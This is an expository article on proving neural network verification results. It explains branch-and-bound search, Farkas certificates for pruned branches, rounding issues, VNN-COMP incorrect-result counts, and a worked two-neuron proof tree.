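# Farkas certificates for pruned branches in neural network verification

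## How verifiers search a neural network, and why a discarded branch needs evidence

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, such as all slightly altered versions of one photograph or all positions of two aircraft within a certain range. Programs called verifiers divide the question into many cases and discard each case in which they can show that the network behaves as required. A Farkas certificate is a list of numbers that lets someone else confirm, by ordinary arithmetic, that the verifier was right to discard a case.

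### From a network to linear constraints

Each neuron in these layered networks takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result $b$ through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $f = \max(b, 0)$. The output layer has no ReLU. A ReLU neuron has two phases. It is active when $b$ is positive and the output equals $b$, and inactive when the output is zero. The neuron is a linear function within each phase. However, the phase depends on the input, and a verifier has to handle all the inputs at once.

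Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, state the problem in its usual form. A verification query asks whether there is an input $x$ and an output $y$ such that the network maps $x$ to $y$ and a condition $P(x, y)$ holds, where $P$ normally describes a violation of the property one wants. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable, or SAT, and the input is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable, or UNSAT, and the property holds. (So UNSAT is the good news, which takes some getting used to.)

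Here is a query small enough to follow by hand. The network has one input $x$ between −2 and 2, two ReLU neurons, and one output:

$$b_1 = x + 1, \quad b_2 = x, \quad f_1 = \max(b_1, 0), \quad f_2 = \max(b_2, 0), \quad y = f_1 - f_2.$$

The desired property is that $y$ stays above −0.25, so the query adds the violation, $y \le -0.25$, as a constraint. Since $b_1$ is always larger than $b_2$ and ReLU never reverses an order, $y$ cannot be negative and the query is UNSAT. A person sees this quickly, but a verifier has to establish it mechanically.

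Everything in the query except the two ReLUs is linear. The weighted sums are linear equations, and the input range and the violation are bounds on variables. Without the ReLUs, the query would be a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, usually with a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. Standard algorithms such as simplex either find values that satisfy all the constraints or establish that there are none.

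One remedy is to fix a neuron's phase. The active phase adds the constraints $f = b$ and $b \ge 0$, and the inactive phase adds $f = 0$ and $b \le 0$. Both pairs are linear, but each covers only some of the inputs. The other remedy is a relaxation, a set of linear constraints that allows every true behaviour of the network and perhaps others. The crudest relaxation drops the connection between $b$ and $f$ and keeps only their ranges. In the example, $f_1$ can then be anywhere from 0 to 3 and $f_2$ anywhere from 0 to 2, so $y$ can fall to −2.

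A tighter relaxation draws a triangle around the ReLU's graph. If $b$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le \frac{u\,(b - l)}{u - l}.$$

For the second neuron, the last inequality is $f_2 \le (x + 2)/2$. The lowest possible $y$ is now −0.5, at $x = -1$ with $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = 0.5$. This bound is much tighter than −2, but it still allows $y \le -0.25$.

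When a relaxation has no solution, the network has no counterexample, because the relaxation includes every possible behavior of the network. But a solution to the relaxation may be spurious. At $x = -1$ the actual network has $f_2 = 0$ and $y = 0$, so the point the relaxation allowed is not a counterexample and the query remains open.

### Branch and bound

The verifier now splits the query by picking a neuron and making two branches, one for each phase. Suppose it picks the second neuron. In the inactive branch, $x \le 0$ and $f_2 = 0$, so $y = f_1 \ge 0$, which contradicts $y \le -0.25$. In the active branch, $x \ge 0$ and $f_2 = x$, while $f_1 \ge x + 1$, so $y \ge 1$, which also contradicts $y \le -0.25$. The two branches cover every input and neither contains a counterexample, so the query is UNSAT after one split.

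Branch and bound applies the same procedure to a real network. The verifier takes a branch and either solves its linear program or uses a faster method to bound the output throughout the branch. If the constraints have no solution, or the bound rules out the violation, the verifier prunes the branch, meaning it doesn't search it further. If it finds a solution, it checks whether that solution also satisfies the true ReLU constraints. If so, the solution is a counterexample and the verifier returns SAT. Otherwise, the verifier picks a neuron whose phase is still open and splits the branch into two smaller ones to search. When it has pruned every branch, it returns UNSAT. Isac and colleagues note that the search always terminates if the splitting strategy is suitable. A verifier that can settle every query this way, given enough time, is called complete.

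Pairs of neurons like those in the example make larger networks hard to verify, because a relaxation that treats each neuron separately ignores that both depend on the same number. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built convolutional networks around many such pairs, with outputs that provably never cross the threshold. Given ten minutes per query, each of the five verifiers they ran settled between 31 and 36 of the 46 queries correctly.

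Verification is NP-complete even for networks with only ReLU neurons and properties that only bound the inputs and outputs, so no known algorithm solves all cases in time that grows polynomially with the network. Each split can double the number of branches, and $n$ neurons whose phases are not yet fixed allow up to $2^n$ combinations. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions, are tiny by the standards of the field, but each has 300 neurons (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and $2^{300}$ is about $10^{90}$. In practice, verifiers explore only a small part of this tree, because many neurons cannot change phase within the given input range and tighter bounds fix the phases of others without a split. Verifiers rely on pruning branches early to keep the search manageable,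 so the pruning must be correct.

### What comes with each answer

When a verifier returns SAT, it also supplies an input. Anyone can run the network on that input and check the output, so bugs in the verifier hardly matter here.

When an ordinary verifier answers UNSAT, it returns only that word. The grounds for the answer are in the branches it pruned, and it keeps no usable record of them. Isac and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, as far as they knew, no neural network verifier could produce a proof of UNSAT.

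This asymmetry is partly inherent in the problem. A problem is in NP when every "yes" has short evidence that one can check quickly, and here the counterexample is that evidence. For NP-complete problems, nobody knows how to give every "no" equally short evidence, and most complexity theorists doubt that it can exist. A proof of UNSAT may therefore be very long, in bad cases comparable in size to the search that produced it, but that is no reason to discard proofs the search has already produced.

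A verifier that fails to prune a branch it could have pruned only loses time, but one that prunes the branch holding the only counterexample gives the wrong answer for the whole network, even if it handles every other branch correctly. The decision to prune is often close, and can depend on whether a computed number is slightly above or below zero. Computers store these numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after nearly every operation. A search repeats these operations over large systems of equations, so small errors can add up.

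In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, and separately Dániel Zombori and colleagues, showed that floating-point error could make a complete verifier certify networks for which counterexamples existed. The algorithms were correct assuming exact arithmetic. These results are now five years old and the tools have changed a good deal, so evidence about current verifiers matters more.

### Wrong answers in the competitions

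VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which the organisers run all the verifiers on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answers, so when two tools disagree, the one that answered SAT must provide a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the UNSAT answer was wrong. An UNSAT answer that no other tool refutes counts as correct.

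In 2025 the organisers scored the competition twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property, with no tolerance, when they ran it on their own machines. The second allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because they had found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. Anyone can check a SAT answer, but close to the boundary the result may depend on the computer. The table gives the incorrect results in the main track for every tool that had any. Its last column comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The totals are sums of the published counts.

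| Verifier | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
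| Total | 62 | 495 | 1,135 |

These numbers need careful interpretation because the organisers also count a missing or invalid counterexample as an incorrect result. A tool can therefore appear in the table for correctly answering SAT but failing to provide a valid counterexample. This kind of error does not harm anyone relying on UNSAT results.

For 2025, though, a large part of the total can be traced to UNSAT answers. Between the two scorings, the number of UNSAT answers with credit fell by 433, which is also the number of new penalties, while the number of SAT answers with credit did not change for any tool. SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433. It samples the network instead of bounding it, and its author describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The other 51 came from tools that do try to prove their answers.

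Thirty of those 51 are the clearest evidence in the 2025 results. They come from SoundnessBench, whose designers planted hard-to-find counterexamples in its queries. Every query in the 2025 set was SAT, and Kaulen and colleagues note that any UNSAT answer there probably indicates a bug. CORA answered UNSAT 18 times and NeuralSAT 12 times, and all thirty answers earned full points under the exact check.

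The other 21 are harder to judge. On the 200 image-classification queries of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV received credit for 190 UNSAT answers under the exact scoring, and α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, received credit for 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so the two tools must have earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 queries. Ladner and colleagues explain that such contradictions can arise because a tolerance loosens the constraints slightly, which may turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one. Under the tolerant scoring, NNV's score on this benchmark fell from 1,900 points, which had put it in first place, to minus 1,140.

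For 2026 the organisers tightened the rules. A counterexample must now meet the input constraints exactly, and the organisers run it in one fixed software environment. If its output falls short of a violation by no more than one ten-thousandth, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's UNSAT answer. This protects correct UNSAT answers from dubious counterexamples, but a wrong UNSAT answer can go unpenalised if the only counterexamples anyone finds lie very close to the boundary.

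The 2026 total is mostly not cause for alarm, because Agate, an unfinished tool by a single developer, produced 955 of the 1,135 incorrect results. The developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled Agate's counterexamples, and the scores are consistent with this. On safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification queries, Agate drew 661 penalties, and the best tools found counterexamples to 662 queries. Other tools produced the remaining 180 incorrect results, including 140 from NeuralSAT and nnenum on safeNLP. The published counts do not show how many of these were false UNSAT answers.

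A lack of penalties is also weak evidence. On 200 queries about vision transformers, ACT answered UNSAT every time, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123 and no other tool on more than 111. Nobody found a counterexample to any of ACT's answers, so it collected all 2,000 points. Its method may be better on these networks, but a bug could have produced the same score. The same uncertainty applies to Vibecheck, which came second overall with no penalties in the main track. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Avoiding penalties against twelve rivals is encouraging, but it establishes only that none of them produced a counterexample good enough to count.

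### Tests with known answers

Another way to test verifiers is to build queries whose answers are known in advance. Troxell and colleagues did this in May 2026 with 225 queries mathematically proven to be UNSAT. In one construction, they compute the exact distance from an input to the nearest change of classification, then ask whether the classification can change within a slightly smaller distance. In another, the first layers map the whole input range to a single point, so the rest of the network can be arbitrarily large and complex without affecting the answer.

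Several of the five verifiers, which included α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the older Marabou, answered SAT on some of these queries. Most of the errors came from numerical tolerances, and setting the distance at 0.999 of the exact limit triggered them in a number of tools. A false SAT is less dangerous than a false UNSAT because someone can check the supposed counterexample by running it. In a separate test, where the distance was beyond the limit and counterexamples certainly existed, a widely used verifier answered UNSAT because of a bug in how it handled output conditions joined by "or". The bug was unrelated to rounding, so more digits of precision would not have prevented the error. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

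Tests of this kind can only find errors on queries designed around a known answer. People run a verifier on a network they want to deploy because nobody knows the answer in advance. The direct remedy is for the verifier to support each UNSAT answer with a proof tree. The tree records the splits and, at each pruned branch, a list of multipliers (a Farkas vector) that shows the branch's constraints contradict each other. Neither competition required such proofs, and the organisers of both the 2025 and 2026 editions list proofs of UNSAT as a "longer term goal".

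## What Farkas' lemma proves about one branch

At a pruned branch, the verifier has a list of linear constraints: the network's weighted sums, the ranges of the variables, the phases it has fixed, a relaxation of the other ReLUs, and the violation. Pruning the branch amounts to claiming that no values satisfy all of them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every true claim of this kind has a simple proof, in which multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them gives a plainly false statement.

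### Adding inequalities until they contradict each other

Write the constraints as $Av \le b$, where $v$ holds the $d$ variables and each row of the matrix $A$, with the matching entry of $b$, is one inequality. An equation counts as two inequalities, one in each direction. The system has no solution exactly when there is a vector $y$, with one multiplier per inequality, such that

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y^\top A = 0, \qquad y^\top b < 0.$$

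For the system $x \le 1$ and $-x \le -2$, the multipliers 1 and 1 give $0 \le -1$.

One half of the lemma has a short proof. Suppose $y$ meets the three conditions and some $v$ satisfies $Av \le b$. Each entry of $y$ is nonnegative, so multiplying each row of $Av \le b$ by the matching entry preserves the inequality, and adding the rows gives $y^\top A v \le y^\top b$. The left side is zero because $y^\top A = 0$, but the right side is negative. This is a contradiction, so no such $v$ exists.

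Anyone who relies on a certificate needs only this half. A proof checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that each of the $d$ columns sums to zero when its entries are weighted by $y$, and that $y^\top b$ is negative. If it stores fractions as pairs of integers, these checks are exact, and it doesn't matter how the verifier found $y$. The checker can also clear the fractions in $y$ by multiplying it by a common denominator, since scaling by a positive number preserves all three conditions.

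The other half guarantees that a suitable $y$ exists whenever the system has no solution. Without it, a verifier could be right to prune a branch and still have no certificate to offer. The usual argument goes through linear programming. Loosen every inequality by the same amount $t$ and look for the smallest $t$ that makes the system solvable:

$$\text{minimise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad Av \le b + t\mathbf{1}, \quad t \ge 0.$$

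Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This program always has a solution, because any $v$ satisfies the constraints if $t$ is large enough. Its optimum $t^*$ is zero if $Av \le b$ has a solution and positive if not.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose variables are multipliers on the constraints of the first. Here the dual is

$$\text{maximise } -y^\top b \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^\top A = 0, \quad \mathbf{1}^\top y \le 1, \quad y \ge 0.$$

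By the strong duality theorem, a linear program with a finite optimum and its dual have the same optimal value. So if $Av \le b$ has no solution, some dual feasible $y$ attains $-y^\top b = t^* > 0$, and that $y$ is a certificate. The number $t^*$ also measures the margin of infeasibility, since it is the smallest amount by which one would have to loosen every inequality to get a solution.

Many textbooks derive strong duality from Farkas' lemma, which would make this argument circular. Fourier–Motzkin elimination proves the lemma without duality. It removes one variable at a time by scaling and adding pairs of inequalities in which the variable has opposite signs. Once all the variables are gone, only comparisons between numbers remain, and one of them is false exactly when the original system had no solution. The multipliers that produced the false comparison form $y$. The method works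 badly as an algorithm because the number of inequalities can grow very quickly.

### The form that verifiers use

Verifiers that use the simplex algorithm arrange the constraints differently. They collect all the variables in a vector $V = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, write the equations as $AV = 0$, and keep a lower and an upper bound for each variable, $l \le V \le u$. They represent a constant in an equation by adding a variable with equal lower and upper bounds. They express $f \ge b$ for a ReLU by adding the equation $a = f - b$, where $a \ge 0$ is a new variable. Fixing a phase then changes only the bounds, so every branch has the same matrix $A$. The active phase adds $b \ge 0$ and $a \le 0$, and the inactive phase adds $b \le 0$ and $f \le 0$.

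Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, state the lemma for this arrangement. Take a vector $w$ with one entry per equation, of either sign, and write the combined equation as $w^\top A V = \sum_i c_i x_i$. The constraints are UNSAT exactly when some $w$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c_i > 0} c_i\, u_i \; + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i\, l_i \; < \; 0.$$

The left side is the largest value that $\sum_i c_i x_i$ can reach within the variables' bounds. A term with a positive coefficient is largest at its variable's upper bound, and a term with a negative coefficient is largest at the lower bound. Any $V$ with $AV = 0$ makes the sum zero. If the largest value is negative, no $V$ can satisfy both $AV = 0$ and the bounds, which proves the easy half again.

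The theorem applies only if every lower bound is no higher than the matching upper bound. A split or a newly derived bound can violate this condition, for instance by requiring $f \le 0$ when the query already requires $f \ge 0.25$. The proof then needs no arithmetic, and Isac and colleagues in 2022 recorded just the name of the variable as the proof.

The bounded form follows from the inequality form, and the derivation explains why $w$ can be so short. We write each equation as two inequalities and each bound as one. A certificate for this longer list has multipliers $r_i$ on the upper bounds and $s_i$ on the lower bounds, besides those on the equations. For every variable to cancel, the bounds must cancel whatever is left of it after the equations are combined, which means $r_i - s_i = c_i$ with the right choice of sign for $w$. It is best to use only the upper bound if $c_i$ is positive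 and only the lower bound if it is negative, because adding the same amount to both multipliers can only raise the total. The checker can therefore work out all the multipliers on the bounds from $w$, so the verifier doesn't need to store them.

### What rounding does to a certificate

The inequality form requires $y^\top A$ to equal zero exactly. A solver that works in floating point rarely delivers that. Take $3x \le 1$ and $-x \le -1$, with the multipliers $1/3$ and 1. If the solver stores $1/3$ as 0.3333, the sum becomes

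$$-0.0001\,x \le -0.6667,$$

which is true for every $x$ above 6,667. The two constraints still contradict each other, but the rounded multipliers no longer prove it, and a strict checker has to reject them.

Suppose the query also limits $x$ to between −10 and 10. Then $-0.0001x$ is at least −0.001, so it cannot be as low as −0.6667, which restores the contradiction. The bounded form makes this repair automatically. It does not require the coefficients to cancel, so the checker can try any $w$. The checker treats the rounded numbers as exact, computes the leftover coefficients and multiplies each by the appropriate bound. If the result is below zero, the branch is empty, even if this $w$ is not the one the solver was trying to compute.

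The cost of a rounding error is easy to estimate. If rounding changes the coefficient $c_i$ by $\delta_i$, the largest value rises by at most

$$\sum_i |\delta_i| \max(|l_i|, |u_i|).$$

A certificate survives as long as this is smaller than the distance between its largest value and zero.

The technique is older than neural network verification. Mixed-integer programming solvers also use linear programs to prune branches, and they have the same trouble with floating point. Steffy and Wolter, in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe how Concorde, a program for the travelling salesman problem, used the bounds on its variables to repair approximate dual solutions. All of Concorde's variables lie between 0 and 1, so the repair weakens the resulting bound very little. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming*,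 extended the idea to any problem whose variables have bounds of reasonable size. They also showed how to replace exact fractions with directed rounding, in which the computer rounds each step in the unfavourable direction. The computed maximum may then be slightly too high but never too low.

The repair fails when bounds are missing. If $x_i$ has no upper bound, a positive $c_i$ makes the largest value infinite, however small the coefficient. In *Verified Linear Programming*, Keil presents a theorem by Christian Jansson that covers these cases. The leftover coefficient can have only one sign if the variable is bounded on only one side, and it must be exactly zero if the variable has no bounds. In the tests by Steffy and Wolter, 31 of the 59 problems lacked some bounds, so they developed a method that takes more computation. It computes an exact correction that makes the equations hold again,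 then shifts the result towards a known interior point until no multiplier is negative.

Neural network queries are better suited to the simple repair because their inputs normally lie in a finite range. Multiplying ranges by weights, layer by layer, then gives finite bounds for every neuron. But these crude bounds tend to grow with depth, and a leftover coefficient adds a larger error when it multiplies a larger bound. A rounding error that is harmless in a small network might therefore invalidate a certificate in a deep one. In the 2022 experiments by Isac and colleagues on small networks, 77 of more than 1.46 million certificates failed the check, although the branches were in fact empty.

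Such failures lead to a rejected proof, not a false UNSAT, provided the checker's arithmetic is exact or rounds in the safe direction. However, a certificate cannot correct errors in $A$, $l$ and $u$. If the verifier rounded the network's weights before building the constraints, the certificate holds for the rounded network.

### Two ways to prune, one set of multipliers

Some verifiers prune a branch because its constraints have no solution. Others instead compute a lower bound on a safety margin, a number that is positive wherever the property holds, and prune the branch if the bound is positive. In the two-neuron example, where $y$ had to stay above −0.25, the margin is $y + 0.25$.

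The multipliers are the same in both cases. Let $Av \le b$ now stand for the branch without the violation, and let the margin be $g^\top v + h$. Suppose $y \ge 0$ satisfies $y^\top A = -g^\top$. Then every $v$ in the branch has

$$g^\top v + h = h - y^\top A v \ge h - y^\top b,$$

so $h - y^\top b$ is a lower bound on the margin. Now add the violation, $g^\top v \le -h$, as one more row and give it the multiplier 1. The variables cancel, because $y^\top A + g^\top = 0$, and the right-hand sides add up to $y^\top b - h$. This is negative exactly when the lower bound is positive. The vector $y$ with a 1 at the end is thus a Farkas certificate for "margin ≤ 0".

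The best $y$ solves the dual of the program that minimises the margin. By strong duality, its bound equals the true minimum over the branch's constraints, provided those constraints have a solution. But Steffy and Wolter point out that every feasible dual solution gives a valid bound, even if it is not optimal. A verifier can therefore stop as soon as the bound rises above zero and still have a complete certificate.

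The argument also works in reverse. If a Farkas certificate gives the violation a positive multiplier, dividing the certificate by that multiplier produces a positive lower bound on the margin. If the multiplier is zero, the other constraints already contradict each other, so no input reaches the branch. This happens, for example, when two phases exclude each other. A certificate with a zero multiplier doesn't involve the property, so it holds for every property checked on the same network and inputs.

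### From the relaxation to the network

The constraints in a branch usually include a relaxation, so the certificate applies to a larger set than the network's actual behaviour. An UNSAT answer still holds for the network, because the larger set includes everything the network can do.

But a query can be UNSAT and still have no certificate until the verifier splits it. Before the split, the relaxation of the two-neuron query had a spurious solution, so by the easy half of the lemma no Farkas vector existed. Searching for better multipliers cannot help then, and the verifier has to tighten the relaxation or split.

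Once splitting has fixed every phase in a branch, the linear constraints describe the network exactly within that branch, so a certificate exists if and only if the branch has no counterexample. Every UNSAT query therefore has a proof tree with a Farkas vector (or a variable with contradictory bounds) at each leaf. But the lemma gives no useful limit on the size of the tree.

This assumes that the relaxation contains every true behaviour of the network. The upper side of the triangle relaxation depends on bounds for the neuron's input. If the verifier calculated an upper bound that is too low, the triangle cuts off part of the network's behaviour, and the verifier may then prune a branch that has a counterexample, even with a valid Farkas certificate. So the bounds need proofs as well. When a bound $g^\top v \le \tau$ follows from linear constraints, a similar vector $y \ge 0$ with $y^\top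 A = g^\top$ and $y^\top b \le \tau$ proves it, again by adding up rows. Bounds that follow from the bend in a ReLU generally need a separate rule, and Isac and colleagues in 2025 treated them as lemmas with their own proofs.

Both forms of the lemma allow only constraints that include their boundary, but the violation of a property such as $y \ge -0.25$ is the strict inequality $y < -0.25$. The simplest solution is to use $y \le -0.25$ instead. This only adds points where $y = -0.25$, so if the larger query is UNSAT, the original one is too. If the lowest output that the constraints allow is exactly $-0.25$, the larger query has a solution, so this method can't prove the original query UNSAT.

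In that case the verifier can prove the bound $y \ge -0.25$ directly, which rules out any lower value. When the rows are added, a strict inequality with a positive multiplier makes the sum strict, and $0 < 0$ is a contradiction just as $0 \le -1$ is. A verifier must not replace the violation with $y \le -0.25 - \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$ and report the original property as proved. That query omits the smallest violations, so a certificate for it shows only that the output never falls below $-0.25$ by $\varepsilon$ or more.

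The two phases of a ReLU cause no such difficulty, because both branches can include the point $b = 0$. The proof then simply covers that point twice.

### How few constraints a certificate needs

An infeasible branch with $d$ variables always has a certificate in the inequality form with at most $d + 1$ nonzero multipliers, even if the branch has thousands of constraints. In the plane, for example, if finitely many half-planes have no point in common, then some set of at most three of them also has none.

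To prove that a certificate needs at most $d + 1$ nonzero multipliers, we first scale it so that its multipliers sum to 1. The multipliers then satisfy $d + 1$ equations: one for each of the $d$ columns that must cancel, and one for the sum. If more than $d + 1$ multipliers are nonzero, there are more unknowns than equations, so we can shift these multipliers along some line without breaking any equation. At least one direction along the line does not increase $y^\top b$, and we move in that direction until a multiplier reaches zero. This must happen because the sum is fixed, so some multipliers shrink. Repeating this leaves at most $d + 1$ nonzero multipliers, with $y^\top b$ still negative. In linear programming, the result is called a basic solution, and the simplex algorithm already produces solutions of this type.

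How much this helps depends on which quantities count as variables. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons, each with a value before and after its ReLU. That makes 610 variables, so at most 611 multipliers are needed, including those on the bounds. Once the verifier has fixed all the phases, every neuron is a linear function of the five inputs. Substituting these functions reduces $d$ to 5, so six inequalities are enough. But the checker must still carry out the substitution itself or receive multipliers for the equations that justify it.

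A related notion from optimisation is the irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that has no solution but gains one as soon as any single constraint is removed. Gleeson and Ryan (1990), in *Identifying Minimally Infeasible Subsystems of Inequalities*, connected these sets to Farkas certificates. Scale all certificates so that $y^\top b = -1$. They then form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides,

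$$\{\, y \ge 0 : \; y^\top A = 0, \; y^\top b = -1 \,\}.$$

Each corner of this polyhedron corresponds to one irreducible subsystem, made up of the constraints with nonzero multipliers there, and every irreducible subsystem corresponds to a corner. A certificate that is not at a corner always uses more constraints than necessary.

Finding one irreducible subsystem is relatively easy. Gurobi, a commercial solver, bases its method on the theorem, with the variable bounds included as constraints. John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks described a simpler procedure in 1991. It removes the constraints one at a time and puts a constraint back only if the remaining system has become solvable. A necessary constraint stays necessary as others are removed, so one pass is enough, and the procedure solves only one linear program per constraint.

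A system can have exponentially many irreducible subsystems, and they can differ greatly in size, so an irreducible subsystem is not necessarily the smallest. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, proved that finding the smallest is NP-hard and that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subsystem within any constant factor of the smallest size. They started from a problem already known to be this hard, solving a system of linear equations with as few nonzero values as possible. For any such system, they constructed an infeasible set of inequalities whose smallest irreducible subsystem has exactly one more inequality than the best solution has nonzero values.

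*A Characterization of Irreducible Infeasible Subsystems in Flow Networks* proves that finding the smallest irreducible subsystem is NP-hard even for the much simpler systems that describe flows through a network of supplies and demands. In these systems, one standard flow computation yields an irreducible subsystem, but not necessarily the smallest. Gurobi's routine does not search for the smallest one.

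Minimising the total number of constraints may be the wrong goal for a verifier. Bounds need no extra storage in the bounded form, and the weighted sums hold in every branch. A certificate is specific to one branch because of the phases that the verifier fixed by splitting. If the contradiction doesn't depend on a particular fixed phase, directly or through bounds derived from it, it also holds in the branch where that neuron has the other phase. *Identifying relatively irreducible infeasible subsystems of linear inequalities* defines subsystems that are irreducible with respect to a chosen part of the constraints, while the rest may appear freely, and characterises them through the same polyhedron of certificates. Since the chosen part may be the whole system, finding the smallest subsystem of this kind is at least as hard in general as minimising the total number of constraints.

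## A complete proof for a network with two neurons

To illustrate their method in 2022, Isac and colleagues used a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, one feeding the other:

$$b_1 = x_1 - x_2, \quad f_1 = \max(b_1, 0), \quad b_2 = -2f_1, \quad f_2 = \max(b_2, 0), \quad y = f_2.$$

The query is whether any input with $x_1$ between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1 produces an output between 0.25 and 0.5. No input does, because $f_1$ is never negative, so $b_2$ is never positive and the network always outputs zero. A verifier has to reach the same conclusion by splitting the query and adding up rows.

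### The query before any split

In the bounded form of Farkas' lemma, the linear part of the query consists of three rows,

$$\begin{aligned} \text{row 1:} \quad & x_1 - x_2 - b_1 = 0, \\ \text{row 2:} \quad & -b_2 - 2f_1 = 0, \\ \text{row 3:} \quad & f_2 - y = 0, \end{aligned}$$

and a range for each variable:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
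| Lower bound | 2 | −1 | −5 | 0 | −10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Upper bound | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The range of $f_2$ comes from row 3, which makes $f_2$ equal to $y$. The ranges of $b_1$, $f_1$ and $b_2$ are wider here than in the paper, which assumes, among other things, that $b_1 \le 0.5$. The example does not work under that assumption, because row 1 requires $b_1$ to be at least $2 - 1 = 1$. The vector $(-1, 0, 0)$ would then give $-x_1 + x_2 + b_1$, which is at most −0.5, and the verifier could stop at the root without splitting anything. For the permitted inputs, $b_1$ and $f_1$ stay between 1 and 4, and $b_2$ between −8 and −2, so the wider ranges include every value these variables can take.

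With these ranges, the linear constraints have a solution:

$$x_1 = 2, \quad x_2 = 1, \quad b_1 = 1, \quad f_1 = 0, \quad b_2 = 0, \quad f_2 = y = 0.25.$$

The solution satisfies all three rows, and every value is within its range. But it violates both ReLU constraints, since $\max(1, 0)$ is 1 rather than 0, and $\max(0, 0)$ is 0 rather than 0.25. The solution is therefore spurious, but because it satisfies the linear constraints, no Farkas vector can refute the root.

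Adding the triangle relaxation doesn't help. The values $b_1 = f_1 = 1$, $b_2 = -2$ and $f_2 = y = 0.25$, with the same inputs, satisfy both triangles. At $b_2 = -2$, the upper side of the triangle for neuron 2 allows $f_2$ to be as high as 4. The verifier therefore has to split. (It could avoid this by using the ReLU itself to go from $b_2 \le 0$ to $f_2 = 0$, but that step is a bound-tightening lemma and needs a proof rule of its own.)

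### The three leaves

Suppose the verifier first splits on neuron 1. The inactive branch adds $b_1 \le 0$ and $f_1 = 0$. Its certificate is $(-1, 0, 0)$, which multiplies row 1 by −1 and ignores the other rows:

$$-x_1 + x_2 + b_1 = 0.$$

Within the branch's bounds, the left side is at most $-2 + 1 + 0 = -1$, so it can't be zero. The inputs force $b_1$ to be at least 1, while the inactive phase requires it to be at most 0.

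The active branch adds $b_1 \ge 0$ and a new row, $b_1 - f_1 = 0$, which becomes row 4. The spurious point with $b_1 = f_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = -2$ satisfies this row too, so the branch has no certificate yet. The verifier then splits on neuron 2.

If neuron 2 is inactive, $f_2$ must be zero, but the query requires $f_2 \ge 0.25$. The proof records only the name $f_2$.

If neuron 2 is active, the branch gains the bound $b_2 \ge 0$ and row 5, $b_2 - f_2 = 0$. The paper's certificate for this leaf is $(-2, 1, 0, -2, 0)$. Multiplying the rows by these numbers and adding them gives

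$$-2(x_1 - x_2 - b_1) + (-b_2 - 2f_1) - 2(b_1 - f_1) = -2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2.$$

The terms in $b_1$ and $f_1$ cancel. The remaining terms sum to at most $-2 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 - 0 = -2$, so again the sum can't be zero. When neuron 1 is active, it outputs at least 1, so the weight of −2 makes $b_2$ at most −2, but the active phase of neuron 2 requires $b_2 \ge 0$.

The complete proof tree is:

- Split on neuron 1
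  - inactive: $(-1, 0, 0)$
  - active: split on neuron 2
    - inactive: $f_2$
    - active: $(-2, 1, 0, -2, 0)$

The two vectors differ in length because the 2022 version adds a row whenever it makes a neuron active. With the variable $a = f - b$ for each ReLU, every vector would have five entries.

### A shorter proof of the same query

Isac and colleagues note that the query may have many other proof trees. One that does not appear in their paper comes from choosing a different certificate for the last leaf, $(0, 1, 0, 0, 1)$. This adds rows 2 and 5:

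$$(-b_2 - 2f_1) + (b_2 - f_2) = -2f_1 - f_2.$$

Since $f_1 \ge 0$ and $f_2 \ge 0.25$, the sum is at most −0.25, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't use row 4 or any bound on $b_1$, so the certificate is valid in both phases of neuron 1, and splitting on neuron 1 was unnecessary. The verifier could have split on neuron 2 alone and finished with two leaves. The proof for the inactive leaf would be the name $f_2$, and the proof for the active leaf would be this certificate.

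The new certificate gives a smaller tree than the paper's, even though it reaches only −0.25 and the paper's reaches −2. A verifier that chose the certificate farther from zero would therefore get the larger tree.

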